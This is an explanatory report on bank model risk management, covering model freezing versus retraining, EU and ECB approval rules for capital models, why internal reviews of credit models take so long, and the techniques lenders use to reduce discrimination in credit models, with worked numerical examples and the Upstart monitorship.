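Kurshan and colleagues argue that long reviews degrade performance because a locked model becomes outdated, along with its data and assumptions. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much performance any model lost. Their main example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when, they say, most AI models in finance had serious accuracy and reliability problems. Firms then struggled to recalibrate and retrain them, partly because of complicated governance.

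A shock of that kind is poor evidence of how models ordinarily degrade over time, because even a model approved the week before the first lockdown would have failed. Faster review could have helped by bringing in the replacement sooner, but the episode can't be used to estimate how much performance a typical credit model loses during a year of waiting.

A bank could measure how much performance it loses by freezing a model if it kept the frozen model running beside a retrained one and tested both on the same later borrowers. Suppose the frozen model's AUROC was 0.78 at launch and is 0.75 two years later, while the retrained model scores 0.76. Freezing then accounts for 0.01 of the fall. Retraining could not recover the other 0.02, perhaps because defaults have become harder to predict. If the bank only compared the frozen model's scores before and after, it would wrongly attribute the whole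 fall to the approval process. Even the 0.01 calls for some caution, because changing only the random seed made almost as much difference in Lin and Wang's study.

### The case for leaving a model alone

A fixed model is easier to audit. If a rejected applicant disputes a decision a year later, the bank can load the same model, enter the same data and get the same score. A bank that retrains every month can do this too if it archives each version, but its validators would have to examine twelve models a year.

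Frequent retraining also weakens outcomes analysis in credit. By the time borrowers accepted in January have a year of history, a bank that retrains monthly has replaced the model twelve times, so it learns how well January's model worked long after it stopped using it. A bank that keeps one version for a year can test that version on all the borrowers accepted during the year.

A model that retrains can also learn from errors in its data. Suppose a software update starts recording unknown incomes as zero. A frozen model will score the affected applicants badly, but its scores will recover as soon as someone repairs the data. A model that retrained in the meantime may have learned that zero income is fairly safe, and will keep that pattern until the next retraining. Similarly, frauds that nobody has reported yet look like legitimate payments in the data, so a fraud model that retrains every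 week on the newest data could learn that the latest tactic is harmless.

Supervisors have their own reasons for preferring fewer changes. In *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, complains of repeated changes to the same model in a short period that don't deal properly with its deficiencies. Such changes waste both banks' and supervisors' time.

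These arguments are strongest for credit, where a bank can't test a new version quickly. They are weaker for fraud, because the bank can check a retrained model against confirmed cases within weeks, and a frozen model may already be missing current tactics. Automatic safeguards, such as rejecting any retrained version that does worse on a fixed set of known frauds, would reduce some of the risk.

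### Asking the supervisor's permission

The strictest form of fixed approval applies to banks in the European Union that use their own models to calculate capital. They estimate how likely their borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose if they did, and a formula turns these estimates into risk weights. A €1 billion portfolio with an average risk weight of 50% counts as €500 million of risk-weighted exposure. At the basic requirement of 8%, the bank must hold €40 million of capital against it. If a new model lowered the average weight to 40%, the requirement would drop to €32 million.

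A bank can gain from a capital model that understates risk, which is a good reason for an outsider to check changes. The bank needs its supervisor's permission before making a material change, must give two months' notice of a less important one, and can notify the supervisor of a minor one afterwards. These rules cover only capital models, so they don't apply to a model used only to screen card applications.

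The EU rules also address what an approval covers. In its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed rules, counts recalibrating a model as a change even if only the data is new, but not feeding current customers' data through an approved model. The EBA thus rejects the view that routine retraining is exempt, which a bank might reasonably have taken from the older text. Under that text, permission related to a bank's methods, processes, controls, data collection and IT systems, and the "on-going alignment" of models to the data was exempt.

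Banks had argued against this. In *FBF response to EBA consultation paper on draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2025), the French Banking Federation warned that routine updates to machine-learning models would congest the approval process. One of its suggestions was that supervisors accept an updating mechanism once, in advance. The EBA replied that credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable, and a bank that updates frequently should analyse why.

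In practice, the draft is gentler on retraining than that reply suggests. What a bank has to do depends on the type of change:

| Change to a capital model | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Recalibration that adds only the latest year of data | Notification afterwards |
| Recalibration that adds older years or corrects faulty data | Notification two months before |
| Switch from a simple linear model to a random forest or neural network | Permission |
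| Any change that cuts risk-weighted exposure past a set threshold | Permission |

One such threshold is a 15% fall in the exposure the model covers, so the example above, with its 20% fall, would need permission however small the technical change. Switching to a complex model needs permission even if capital doesn't change, because the EBA considers such models harder to interpret and challenge.

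The biggest hurdle for machine learning is thus its first use. But retraining could also require permission, because a bank needs it for any change that fundamentally alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across rating grades, by a measure that each bank sets for itself. Equally accurate machine-learning models can disagree about individual borrowers, so a retrained model may well move more people between grades than a recalibrated scorecard would.

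### How long permission takes

Banks say supervisory review of a material model change can take years. The EBA Banking Stakeholder Group wrote in *Banking Stakeholder Group's response to Consultation on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2025) that a material change at a bank under ECB supervision always leads to an investigation, and that the whole process "can last several years". The French Banking Federation used almost the same words the day before, so the two estimates may not be independent. Neither group gives an average or says how many cases took that long.

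The supervisors accept the general complaint. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) describes the time frame as "currently lengthy" and acknowledges that banks must maintain several versions of a model while they wait. The EBA adds that the delays postpone the repair of known deficiencies, so a flawed model can stay in use for longer. It attributes part of the delay to banks that are not ready to put a new model into operation.

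Rough figures exist for Britain, which has its own process. In a survey that the consultancy Grant Thornton described in 2026 for the trade body UK Finance, 78% of respondents said that approval of a capital model took more than 18 months, and a third had waited over two years for the regulator's feedback. The sample was small, and the percentages would fit seven and three respondents out of nine. It also included firms seeking approval for the first time, which takes more work than approving a change.

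Since 1 October 2026, the ECB has offered euro area banks a faster route. A bank can start using a changed credit risk model shortly after submitting a complete application, but risk weights can't fall below 98% of their current level until an on-site investigation is over (ECB, 2026). In the example, the new model's average weight of 40% would count as 49%, so the bank would hold €39.2 million of capital instead of €32 million. It could use the better model at once but would have to wait for most of the capital saving. This seems sensible, since the saving gives the bank a motive to understate risk.

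The ECB also wants to carry out fewer investigations at banks' request. Banks' applications triggered more than 90% of its 74 on-site model investigations in 2025. The EBA's draft would help by classifying fewer changes as material, though it does not rely on capital thresholds alone, which would have cut the number of material changes by about 70%. The draft was still awaiting adoption by the European Commission in July 2026 (Donnery and Amis, 2026, *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*).

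The reform shortens the supervisor's part of the process, but the ECB can still make a bank wait for the investigation in sensitive cases. Even on the fast route, the bank's internal control function must first confirm that the new model complies with the rules. The ECB's *Internal model investigations* procedure also requires the bank to be ready to introduce the model within three months of the decision.

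## How long do reviews take, and why?

Published figures for how long a model takes to get through a bank range from four weeks to 18 months, mainly because the sources time different parts of the process. Some cover validation alone, others the whole series of internal approvals, and others the full path from an idea to a model in use.

### What the figures measure

Validation alone is the shortest of these periods. McKinsey's *Model risk management 2.0 evolves to address continued uncertainty of risk-related events* gives average times by risk tier, based on the firm's survey of banks in about 2021. The first validation of a model took US banks an average of 12 weeks in the highest tier, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. It took European banks 20, 13 and 9 weeks.

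Kurshan, Shen and Chen write that banks promise in their own guidelines that AI reviews will take weeks or months, but that in practice the end-to-end process, including all its committees, frequently takes "close to a year or longer". They report no measurements, so their estimate is best treated as the testimony of experienced practitioners rather than as an average review time.

The longest estimates count from the initial idea for a model. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* puts the time to market at 15 to 18 months, based on a 2022 survey of model risk executives at 27 North American banks. That includes finding the data, building the model and testing it in the bank's systems. Experian (2023), a credit bureau that also sells software to lenders, surveyed 415 consumer lenders in the United States, Britain and Brazil. The lenders estimated that a new credit-decision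 model takes 15 months on average, according to Experian's *Financial Institutions Need to Accelerate Model Velocity*. Those who mainly remember their slowest projects will probably estimate too high.

In October 2025, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, argued in a submission to the White House's science office that applying SR 11-7 to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approvals of new and updated tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). That figure is the maximum added delay, not the total review time, and it concerns a different kind of tool from a boosted-tree credit model.

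| What the figure covers | Time | Where it comes from | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First validation, highest tier | 12 weeks in the US, 20 in Europe (averages) | McKinsey survey, about 2021 | Advises banks on model risk |
| All internal reviews of an AI model | Frequently close to a year or longer | Experience of Kurshan and colleagues | Developers who propose more automation |
| Idea to deployment | 15–18 months | McKinsey survey of 27 banks, 2022 | Advises banks on shortening the path |
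| New credit model, start to finish | 15 months (average estimate) | Experian survey of 415 lenders | Sells software for deploying models |
| Extra delay for AI tools | Up to 9 months | Bank Policy Institute, reported by PYMNTS | Lobbied to narrow the guidance |

Every source in the table would gain if readers thought reviews were slow. Experian repeated its 15-month figure when it launched a product for deploying models faster. The Bank Policy Institute had called for the repeal of SR 11-7, and the Risk.net article *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* describes senior model risk executives at US banks as at odds with the institute. Those executives run the reviews, so they have an interest too, but the disagreement shows the institute wasn't speaking for everyone at its member banks.

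The figures are compatible because twelve weeks of validation is only about a sixth of the 15 to 18 months it takes to get a new model into use. This fraction is rough, since the two numbers come from different surveys, but it suggests that halving validation time would get a model into use only about six weeks sooner. McKinsey lists causes of delay at every stage, including cumbersome data access, legal and compliance staff who join late, and computing environments that don't match.

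A year of internal review is harder to fit in, because it would leave only three to six months to come up with the idea, get the data, and build and deploy the model. The year-long reviews are probably the difficult cases, and the year probably also includes some development work, because developers have to change the model whenever a committee objects.

It is also unclear how much of the time is due to machine learning. McKinsey averages validation times by tier, and a tier can include both scorecards and boosted-tree models. A bank would have to compare the two types within one tier, for similar uses, to find out whether machine learning takes longer. The figures are much stronger evidence that getting a model into use is slow than that machine learning is the reason.

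### Committees, locked versions and restarts

Kurshan and colleagues blame the length of reviews mainly on complicated sequences of committees and a lack of automation. Any committee may hold further reviews, such as one for each country or territory where the bank will use the model. A significant change in any of these reviews restarts the process.

One committee's recommendation may also conflict with another's, as Kurshan and colleagues note. The business may favour a riskier model that performs better, while compliance staff want the opposite. Developers can't easily prepare for these conflicts because the review steps and target metrics are often customised for each model, and they vary between review teams and over time.

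An invented example gives an idea of how much restarts matter. Suppose a model has to pass four reviews in a row, each taking six weeks, and a failure at any of them sends it back to the first. Without failures, the process takes 24 weeks. Let p be the chance of passing any one review, and Eₖ the expected number of reviews needed to pass k in a row. The model needs Eₖ₋₁ reviews to pass the first k − 1, then one more. With probability 1 − p it fails that one and has to start again:

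Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ

Solving this gives Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p. Starting from E₀ = 0, four steps lead to:

E₄ = (1/p⁴ − 1)/(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, the expected number of reviews is 7.2, which takes 43 weeks. The average falls to 31 weeks if p is 0.9 and rises to 63 weeks if p is 0.7.

Review times also vary widely around the average. At p = 0.8, 41% of models pass all four reviews at the first attempt and finish in 24 weeks, which is by far the most common outcome. But 26% take more than a year. This could explain why a bank's developers may remember a review that took a year when its guidelines list a time of months. The guidelines describe a model that passes every review the first time, but most models in the example fail at least once.

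Most of the extra time comes from the rule that a model must go back to the start after failing a review. If a model had to repeat only the review it failed, it would need 4/0.8 = 5 reviews on average, or 30 weeks. So of the 19 weeks failures add, 6 come from repeating failed reviews and 13 from repeating reviews the model had already passed.

Under the same rule, adding a fifth six-week review with the same pass rate would raise the average from 43 weeks to 62, an increase of about three times the length of the review itself. If a new fairness technique required another committee's review, its developers would have good reason to worry about the delay.

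The order of the reviews matters too. Suppose three of the four have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other, perhaps the fair lending review, has a rate of 0.5. The average time is 39 weeks if the difficult review comes first and 57 weeks if it comes last, because a late failure wastes the earlier approvals. Kurshan and colleagues describe something close to the second case. They write that regulatory requirements apply throughout a model's life but most governance feedback arrives after development, so problems surface late and cause restarts.

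The example leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way:

- Repairs take time. At p = 0.8, a model fails 1.4 times on average before it gets through. If developers need four weeks to fix it each time, the average rises from 43 weeks to 49.
- Reviewers work faster on a model they already know. If a repeat review takes two weeks, the average falls to about 30 weeks.
- The pass rate should rise after a repair, although the new version may give another committee something to object to.
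- A committee may approve a model with conditions instead of rejecting it, and a bank may abandon one that keeps failing. More than half (55%) of the lenders in the Experian survey had built models that never went into use, though a rejected review is only one possible reason.
- Each review starts immediately, with no queue.

The second point shows that a restart need not cause a severe delay. The delay depends heavily on whether reviewers check only what has changed or review the new version as if they had never seen the model. With boosted trees, reviewers may have to repeat most of their tests, so the full six weeks is a more realistic assumption for machine learning than for a scorecard.

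### Waiting for a validator

Queues probably cause much of the delay. Kurshan and colleagues write that backlogs and the limited capacity of model risk teams partly determine when reviews take place. The number of models has also grown quickly, by 10–25% a year at large institutions according to an older McKinsey article, *The evolution of model risk management*. McKinsey later found that US banks' model inventories had grown by about 31% since 2021, partly because banks merged and partly because they started counting more things as models.

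Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), which covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found slightly fewer models at small and medium-sized banks than in 2023, but many more at large ones. Excluding the biggest outliers, small banks averaged 58 models and large banks 365. Validation work can increase even when the number of models is stable. In the latest survey behind McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, which covers the same broad region, the number of validations had risen by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation the following year.

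A rise of 10% sounds manageable, but it can have a much larger effect on a team that is already busy. Suppose a team can validate 50 models a year, one at a time, and receives 40. In the simplest queueing model, in which submissions arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average time from submission to completion is:

time in years = 1/(capacity − submissions)

That gives 1/(50 − 40) = 0.1 years, or about 5 weeks. If submissions rise by 10% to 44, the average is 9 weeks. Another 10% rise brings it to more than 32 weeks. The validation itself still takes about a week, and the rest is waiting. Real teams work on several models at once and can move urgent ones forward, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a team that runs close to its capacity will have long queues even if nobody works slowly.

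Model risk teams are getting more AI work with flat resources, according to Risk.net's survey of 44 banks for *Model Risk* (2026). *ProSight's Model Risk Survey Highlights Core Principles, Challenges As Focus, Regulation Shift* (ProSight Financial Association, 2026) reports that respondents at banks of every size said they had fewer staff than they needed. Cost was the most common barrier to expanding validation, mentioned by 69%, followed by talent and resources at 55% each, while only 18% mentioned technology. Some of the waiting is therefore a budget decision, since a bank could shorten its queue by paying for more validators if it could find them.

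Banks also spend scarce time on models that matter little, as they complain in the Risk.net article *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*. McKinsey's averages from about 2021 show how this might happen. US banks took 12 weeks to validate a top-tier model for the first time and 7 weeks for a periodic validation. For third-tier models, the least risky, they took 4 weeks each time, which left less time for new models. In the ProSight survey, more than half the respondents reviewed even their lower tiers every 12 months, although about 30% of institutions did not validate their lowest-risk models at all.

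### Writing it all down

The most detailed account of the developers' side comes from a study at the Dutch bank ING. Haakman and colleagues, two of whom worked at the bank, interviewed 17 people there, including data scientists, engineers and two advisers from model risk management. They asked most participants to describe a recent machine-learning project stage by stage, then checked the answers against the bank's internal documents.

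An IT manager in Haakman and colleagues' study said that 70% of the time "people are writing Word documents to explain their code is compliant". The remark is a poor basis for a statistic because the manager was talking about people in general and had not recorded anyone's hours. Three other participants said that work on data takes up most of a machine-learning project, and both statements can't be true of the same project. Haakman and colleagues also warn that the number of people who support a finding has no quantitative meaning in their study. They do conclude that developers put considerable effort into the documents, which is a safer claim.

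Developers at ING document the model's purpose, method, inputs, outputs, assumptions and limitations, how they tested it and how well it performed. They also record the difficulties they met, their main technical decisions, and why they chose this model over others. Colleagues then review the text much as they would review code.

Some of this work would be worth doing without a regulator. Participants said that documentation lets other people reproduce a model, helps new team members and makes the developers look at the model as a whole. The IT manager who complained about the time also considered it necessary. Poor documents also cause delays. In the older McKinsey article, 76% of respondents named incomplete or poor submissions as the largest barrier to their validation timelines. A submission might lack data, a monitoring plan or another model that feeds into the one under review.

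This makes it hard to say whose fault a slow review is. Kurshan and colleagues, writing as developers, blame the committees. If the people who answered McKinsey's question were mostly model risk staff, as in its 2022 survey, they unsurprisingly blamed the submissions. Both groups could be describing the same restart. For example, a validator may return a file because the monitoring plan is missing, and the developer sees this as another round of review.

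The ING study also shows delays that have little to do with validation. Developers must formally request sensitive data, and they can use only software packages that the bank has approved. Sometimes a second team has to rewrite a finished model in another programming language before the bank can use it.

### Too few people who know machine learning

Validators can only challenge methods they understand. At ING, the traditional risk teams at first lacked the expertise to evaluate machine-learning models with confidence. Reviews take longer when developers have to teach the reviewers, and they may also be worse because the reviewers depend on the people they are supposed to be checking.

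In the Deloitte survey, 65% of large banks had less than 5% of their validation staff working on AI models. At one of these banks with 60 validators, two people might cover all of the AI models. This doesn't prove a shortage, since two could be enough for a few models, but skills were among the three challenges of AI that banks mentioned most, along with explainability and data quality. Banks also tend to have more developers than validators. Of the large banks surveyed, 54% had more than 100 people developing models, while 84% had fewer than 100 validating them.

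The shortage of expertise also affects modelling teams. McKinsey reports that many consist of data scientists who don't know how validation works. They may leave out evidence that an experienced credit modeller would have included, and the validators then have to ask for it.

### Rules that banks apply more strictly than they have to

Banks create some of the delay themselves. An earlier letter from the Bank Policy Institute (2021) describes how its member banks applied the same guidance differently to tools for detecting money laundering and sanctions breaches. Some banks treated nearly all of these tools as models, and others far fewer. Some tailored the validation, granted waivers or let urgent tools into use early, while others treated the tools almost the same as their other models.

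The institute said the substantial delays occurred at banks that defined "model" broadly and required full validation before use. It attributed the delays to testing, documentation and educating validators, but did not say how long they lasted. A bank could avoid part of the wait by defining the term more narrowly or validating some tools after a pilot, but it would risk using a faulty tool in the meantime.

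Member banks said they were not entirely free to choose because examiners frequently treated the guidance as binding, although the agencies had stated that it did not have the force of law. As a result, banks spent significant resources documenting whether their sanctions software would catch unrealistic spellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@". The institute has an obvious interest in blaming examiners, and the letter contains only the banks' side. Still, a cautious bank will probably write any document it expects an examiner to ask for, whether or not the guidance requires it.

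The institute made this complaint about only some models. In the same letter, it wrote that its members appreciated that the guidance could make credit, capital and liquidity models more effective.

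## How do lenders reduce discrimination in a model, and what do the newer techniques add?

US lenders rarely know an applicant's race. Mortgage applicants may disclose it, but lenders generally don't have this information for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models. They found that most lenders estimate race even where they could ask for it.

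### Measuring a gap without recording race

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then updates those shares using the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 65% are white and 5% belong to other groups. Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans or members of other groups to live in the applicant's area. The weights for the three groups are 0.30 × 4 = 1.20, 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 1.90, gives a 63% chance that the applicant is Black, 34% that they are white and 3% that they belong to another group. The lender can then count this person as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.34 of a white one when calculating each group's approval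 rate.

Now suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, about 2,000 of them Black and 8,000 white. Its model approves 45% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones. The adverse impact ratio is the first rate divided by the second:

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

This ratio is below the common benchmark of 0.80, which comes from a rule of thumb for hiring. The lender finds an alternative model that approves 49% of Black applicants and 59% of white applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.83. The alternative is slightly less accurate, misclassifying 20.2% of borrowers instead of 20.0%. Both models approve 5,700 people, but the alternative approves 80 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white ones.

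The benchmark is only a convention. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's outside review of an online lending platform, uses a stricter one of 0.90. It also requires the gap to be more than two standard errors wide, so that chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap in the example is about 12 standard errors wide. With the same approval rates but only 200 applicants, it would be 1.7 standard errors wide, and the lender could not rule out chance.

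A ratio of approval rates also depends on the cutoff, which a bank may choose only after its developers have finished the model. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, therefore compare the groups' whole score distributions:

distance = ∫ |F₁(t) − F₀(t)| dt

F₁(t) is the share of the protected group that scores t or less, and F₀(t) is the same share for the comparison group. The formula adds up the gap in approval rates between the two groups over every possible cutoff. If the two distributions have the same shape but one lies 20 points lower, the distance is 20 points.

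A gap does not prove illegal discrimination. In a disparate impact case, the lender can argue that the model serves a legitimate business need. The question is then whether a less discriminatory model would also serve that need. Developers use the techniques below to look for such a model.

### Reviewing and removing inputs

In the simplest technique, reviewers check the proposed inputs before training and remove protected characteristics and anything without a plausible link to repayment. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs, according to a former regulator whom Black and colleagues interviewed. Developers may not use red inputs, and yellow ones need more analysis.

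A lender can review the list of inputs without data on protected groups, but it needs that data to test for close proxies, which are inputs that predict repayment solely or largely because they are correlated with a protected characteristic. Relman Colfax found inputs that could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but no evidence that this link to age was the only or main reason they predicted repayment. A lender can also keep such an input but make it less precise. If it caps the age of an account at 120 months, the model treats a 10-year-old account and a 40-year-old one alike.

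A validator has to check that the reviewers covered every input and had a reason for each one they kept. Combinations of inputs are harder to check. Relman Colfax tested inputs one at a time and warned that a machine-learning model could combine harmless ones into a proxy for a protected characteristic. Even a model with no proxies can have an adverse impact ratio of 0.75, so the review protects against disparate treatment much better than against disparate impact.

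Drop-one analysis directly targets the gap between groups. Developers remove one input, retrain the model, measure its accuracy and the gap, then put the input back and try the next. If removing an input raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.78 and hardly affects accuracy, they can leave it out or replace it with another that predicts about as well. Relman Colfax points out that the OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring already described substituting a "comparably predictive variable". Developers use data on groups only to measure the result after each retraining.

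The only way to reduce discrimination in a traditional model is to add or drop inputs, according to *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a practitioners' paper. This often achieves little with boosted trees. Income, salary deposits and monthly spending carry much of the same information, so if developers remove one, the trees will rely more on the other two. The gap between groups might shrink only if developers removed all three. Drop-one analysis of a model with 50 inputs covers only the 50 single removals, but there are also 1,225 pairs and more than a quadrillion subsets in total.

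The results fit in a short table that a validator can check line by line. But a small improvement may come from the random seed, so the validator should ask developers to repeat any promising removal with several seeds.

### Searching among many models

Developers can instead train hundreds or thousands of candidate models, varying the inputs, the random seed, and settings such as tree depth. They discard every model that loses too much accuracy, then pick the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups. They need data on groups only for that last choice.

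The existence of many equally accurate models makes it hard for a validator to justify any one of them, but it also lets the lender choose among them. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a less discriminatory alternative exists "in nearly all cases" where a model has a disparate impact.

A lender could always train another hundred models, however, so it needs a reason to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, compare the cost c of training one more model with the value b of reducing the gap by one unit. The lender can stop when

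b × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ c

The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, but the method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The lender can show this limit to a court or its own compliance staff. On public credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough in every case. After that, each new model brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the improvement was already tiny after fewer than 10 models. These results apply to repeating one fixed random procedure and don't measure what a lender would gain by collecting better data.

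Choosing the best of many models also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true ratio of 0.78, and sampling error gives each measured ratio a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors were independent, the best-looking candidate would have a measured ratio of about 0.81. The lender would think it had cleared the 0.80 benchmark, although the model's true ratio was still 0.78. In practice, the models score the same applicants, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is smaller. A validator should still measure the chosen model again on applicants who weren't used to choose it.

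Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replace random candidates with an exact search. Their program considers all linear models and solves this problem:

minimise: the gap between groups in wrongful rejections

subject to: wrongful rejections ≤ current rate + ε₁, and wrongful approvals ≤ current rate + ε₂

A wrongful rejection is turning down someone who would have repaid, and a wrongful approval is lending to someone who defaults. If the allowances for both errors are zero, the alternative model can't make more errors of either kind than the current one. If the program runs to the end, it returns the least discriminatory linear model that meets the conditions on those data, or proves that none exists. The program uses group membership to choose the model's weights, so it belongs partly with the training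 methods described below.

Gillis and colleagues tried this in 18 audits, one for each combination of three public datasets, two types of current model and three scenarios. They trained the current model on 60% of the data, searched on another 20% and kept the last 20% for testing. The program found a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and the improvement held up on the test data in 15. In one audit, the gap in wrongful rejections between people with thin credit files and people with fuller ones fell from 13.9% to 3.3%, though having a thin file is not a protected characteristic.

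The figures from the search data overstate how well the alternatives perform, because the program measured them on the same borrowers it had fitted them to. In one dataset, the search used about 200 of the 1,000 German borrowers. In one audit on that dataset, the current model wrongly rejected 36.2% of good borrowers and the alternative wrongly rejected none, which no real credit model achieves. With 56 inputs and 200 people, the alternative had probably memorised much of the sample. The 15 out of 18 result is a much better guide to what a lender could expect.

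### Changing the training

In all but the exact search, developers train ordinary models and then choose among them. They can also train a single model to reduce the gap. One way is to add a penalty to the quantity that the training program minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap

The developers choose λ, which sets how much extra error they will accept for a smaller gap. In the opening example, the original model has an error of 0.200 and a gap of 0.15 between the two approval rates. The alternative has an error of 0.202 and a gap of 0.10. If λ is 0, the program selects the original. If λ is 0.1, error plus λ times the gap is 0.215 for the original and 0.212 for the alternative, so the program selects the alternative. The two models tie at λ = 0.04.

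Adversarial debiasing uses a second model in place of a fixed formula for the gap. Developers train this second model, the adversary, to predict each applicant's group from the credit model's scores. If it predicts well, the scores carry information about group membership. The program then adjusts the credit model to lower a different total:

total = credit model's prediction error − λ × adversary's prediction error

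Because of the minus sign, the credit model's total improves when the adversary's predictions get worse. Training alternates between the two models until the adversary does little better than chance.

Both methods need data on groups throughout training. The finished credit model takes only the ordinary inputs, so a lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group to use it.

A validator has much more to check than with drop-one analysis:

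- The choice of λ. Developers should show the error and the gap for a range of values, so that the validator can see what the bank gave up.
- The strength of the adversary. A very simple adversary may fail because it is weak, even though the groups' scores still differ. The validator can train a stronger one on the finished scores.
- Where the smaller gap came from. A model can narrow it by predicting less accurately for one group, which lawyers and statisticians call differential validity.
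- Whether inputs still have sensible effects. The program might have reduced the gap by giving less weight to missed payments, and the validator needs to know if it did.

There is little evidence on how well these methods work at real lenders. One engineer told Black and colleagues that an adversarial method was "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis", but this is one person's account, without figures.

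### Adjusting finished scores

The last technique changes the model's output but not the model itself. In the crudest version, a lender would approve white applicants who score at least 650 and Black applicants who score at least 620. Separate cutoffs can close any gap in approval rates, but the lender would be using race in every decision, which is plainly disparate treatment.

Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the card lender Discover Financial Services, propose a more careful version. Staff first use estimated race to measure the gap in scores between racial groups. If the gap is too large, they identify the inputs that contribute most to it. Then they build an adjusted score that weakens the influence of those inputs, without using race or estimated race in the adjustment. The bank doesn't have to retrain the model.

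Miroshnikov and colleagues consider it unacceptable under US lending law for a method to explicitly use protected status in training or prediction. Black and colleagues disagree with the broader view that data on protected status can have no place in model development.

When a score has been adjusted, a validator has to check that the bank has recalculated the chance of default that goes with each score, because the old figures describe the unadjusted model. The validator also has to check that the bank bases the reasons it gives rejected applicants on the adjusted score. The bank could easily overlook either step.

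### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The search for an alternative depends on what counts as "about as accurate". *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three standards that lenders use. An alternative may be acceptable if it is within one or two percentage points of the current model, if it falls within the statistical uncertainty of the current model's performance, or if it still beats an earlier version of the lender's system. The alternative in the opening example, which loses 0.2 points, would easily pass the first standard, but a lender that accepts no loss would reject it.

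The longest public argument about discrimination in a lending model concerns Upstart, a platform that uses machine learning to assess and price loans for banks and investors. Its model uses information about borrowers' education. In 2020 a consumer group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were paying more for loans. Upstart disputed this, but then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

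The firm found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, which triggered a search. Its team tried many combinations of inputs and settings and concentrated on two of the alternatives, called Model 2 and Model 4. Relman Colfax compared them with Upstart's existing model:

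| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in Upstart's undisclosed units | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Improves more, to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which Relman Colfax knew to be false. All three models appeared to predict too many defaults.

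Relman Colfax used cross-validation to decide which alternative was accurate enough. Analysts divide past loans into five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on each part. The average error of Upstart's model had a standard error of 10 points, so the firm would accept an alternative whose average error was at most 10 points higher, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

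Upstart objected that the two models should be compared on the same loans. For example, suppose the existing model's errors on the five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 500 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 is within one standard error. But the alternative is clearly less accurate, because its error is higher on all five parts.

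Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether an alternative is less accurate. As Relman Colfax pointed out, it can't show whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business, but the firm's range doesn't measure that either. Using 15 parts instead of five would have cut the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed, although the loans and the money at stake were the same. Despite its faults, the estimated loss of profit is more relevant to whether the difference matters to the business.

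Relman Colfax had one piece of evidence that small performance differences shrink on newer loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts. However, the team had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, which gave the alternative an advantage no lender could have had at the time.

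Upstart replaced its model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm never recommended adopting Model 2. Instead, it asked Upstart to apply the same methods to later versions. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the firm reported that Upstart had adopted the 0.90 benchmark, better search procedures and most other recommendations, but not the accuracy standard. Upstart said it had also developed adversarial debiasing but planned to use it mainly for ratios below 0.80 because of the cost. The firm did not verify how well the technique worked.

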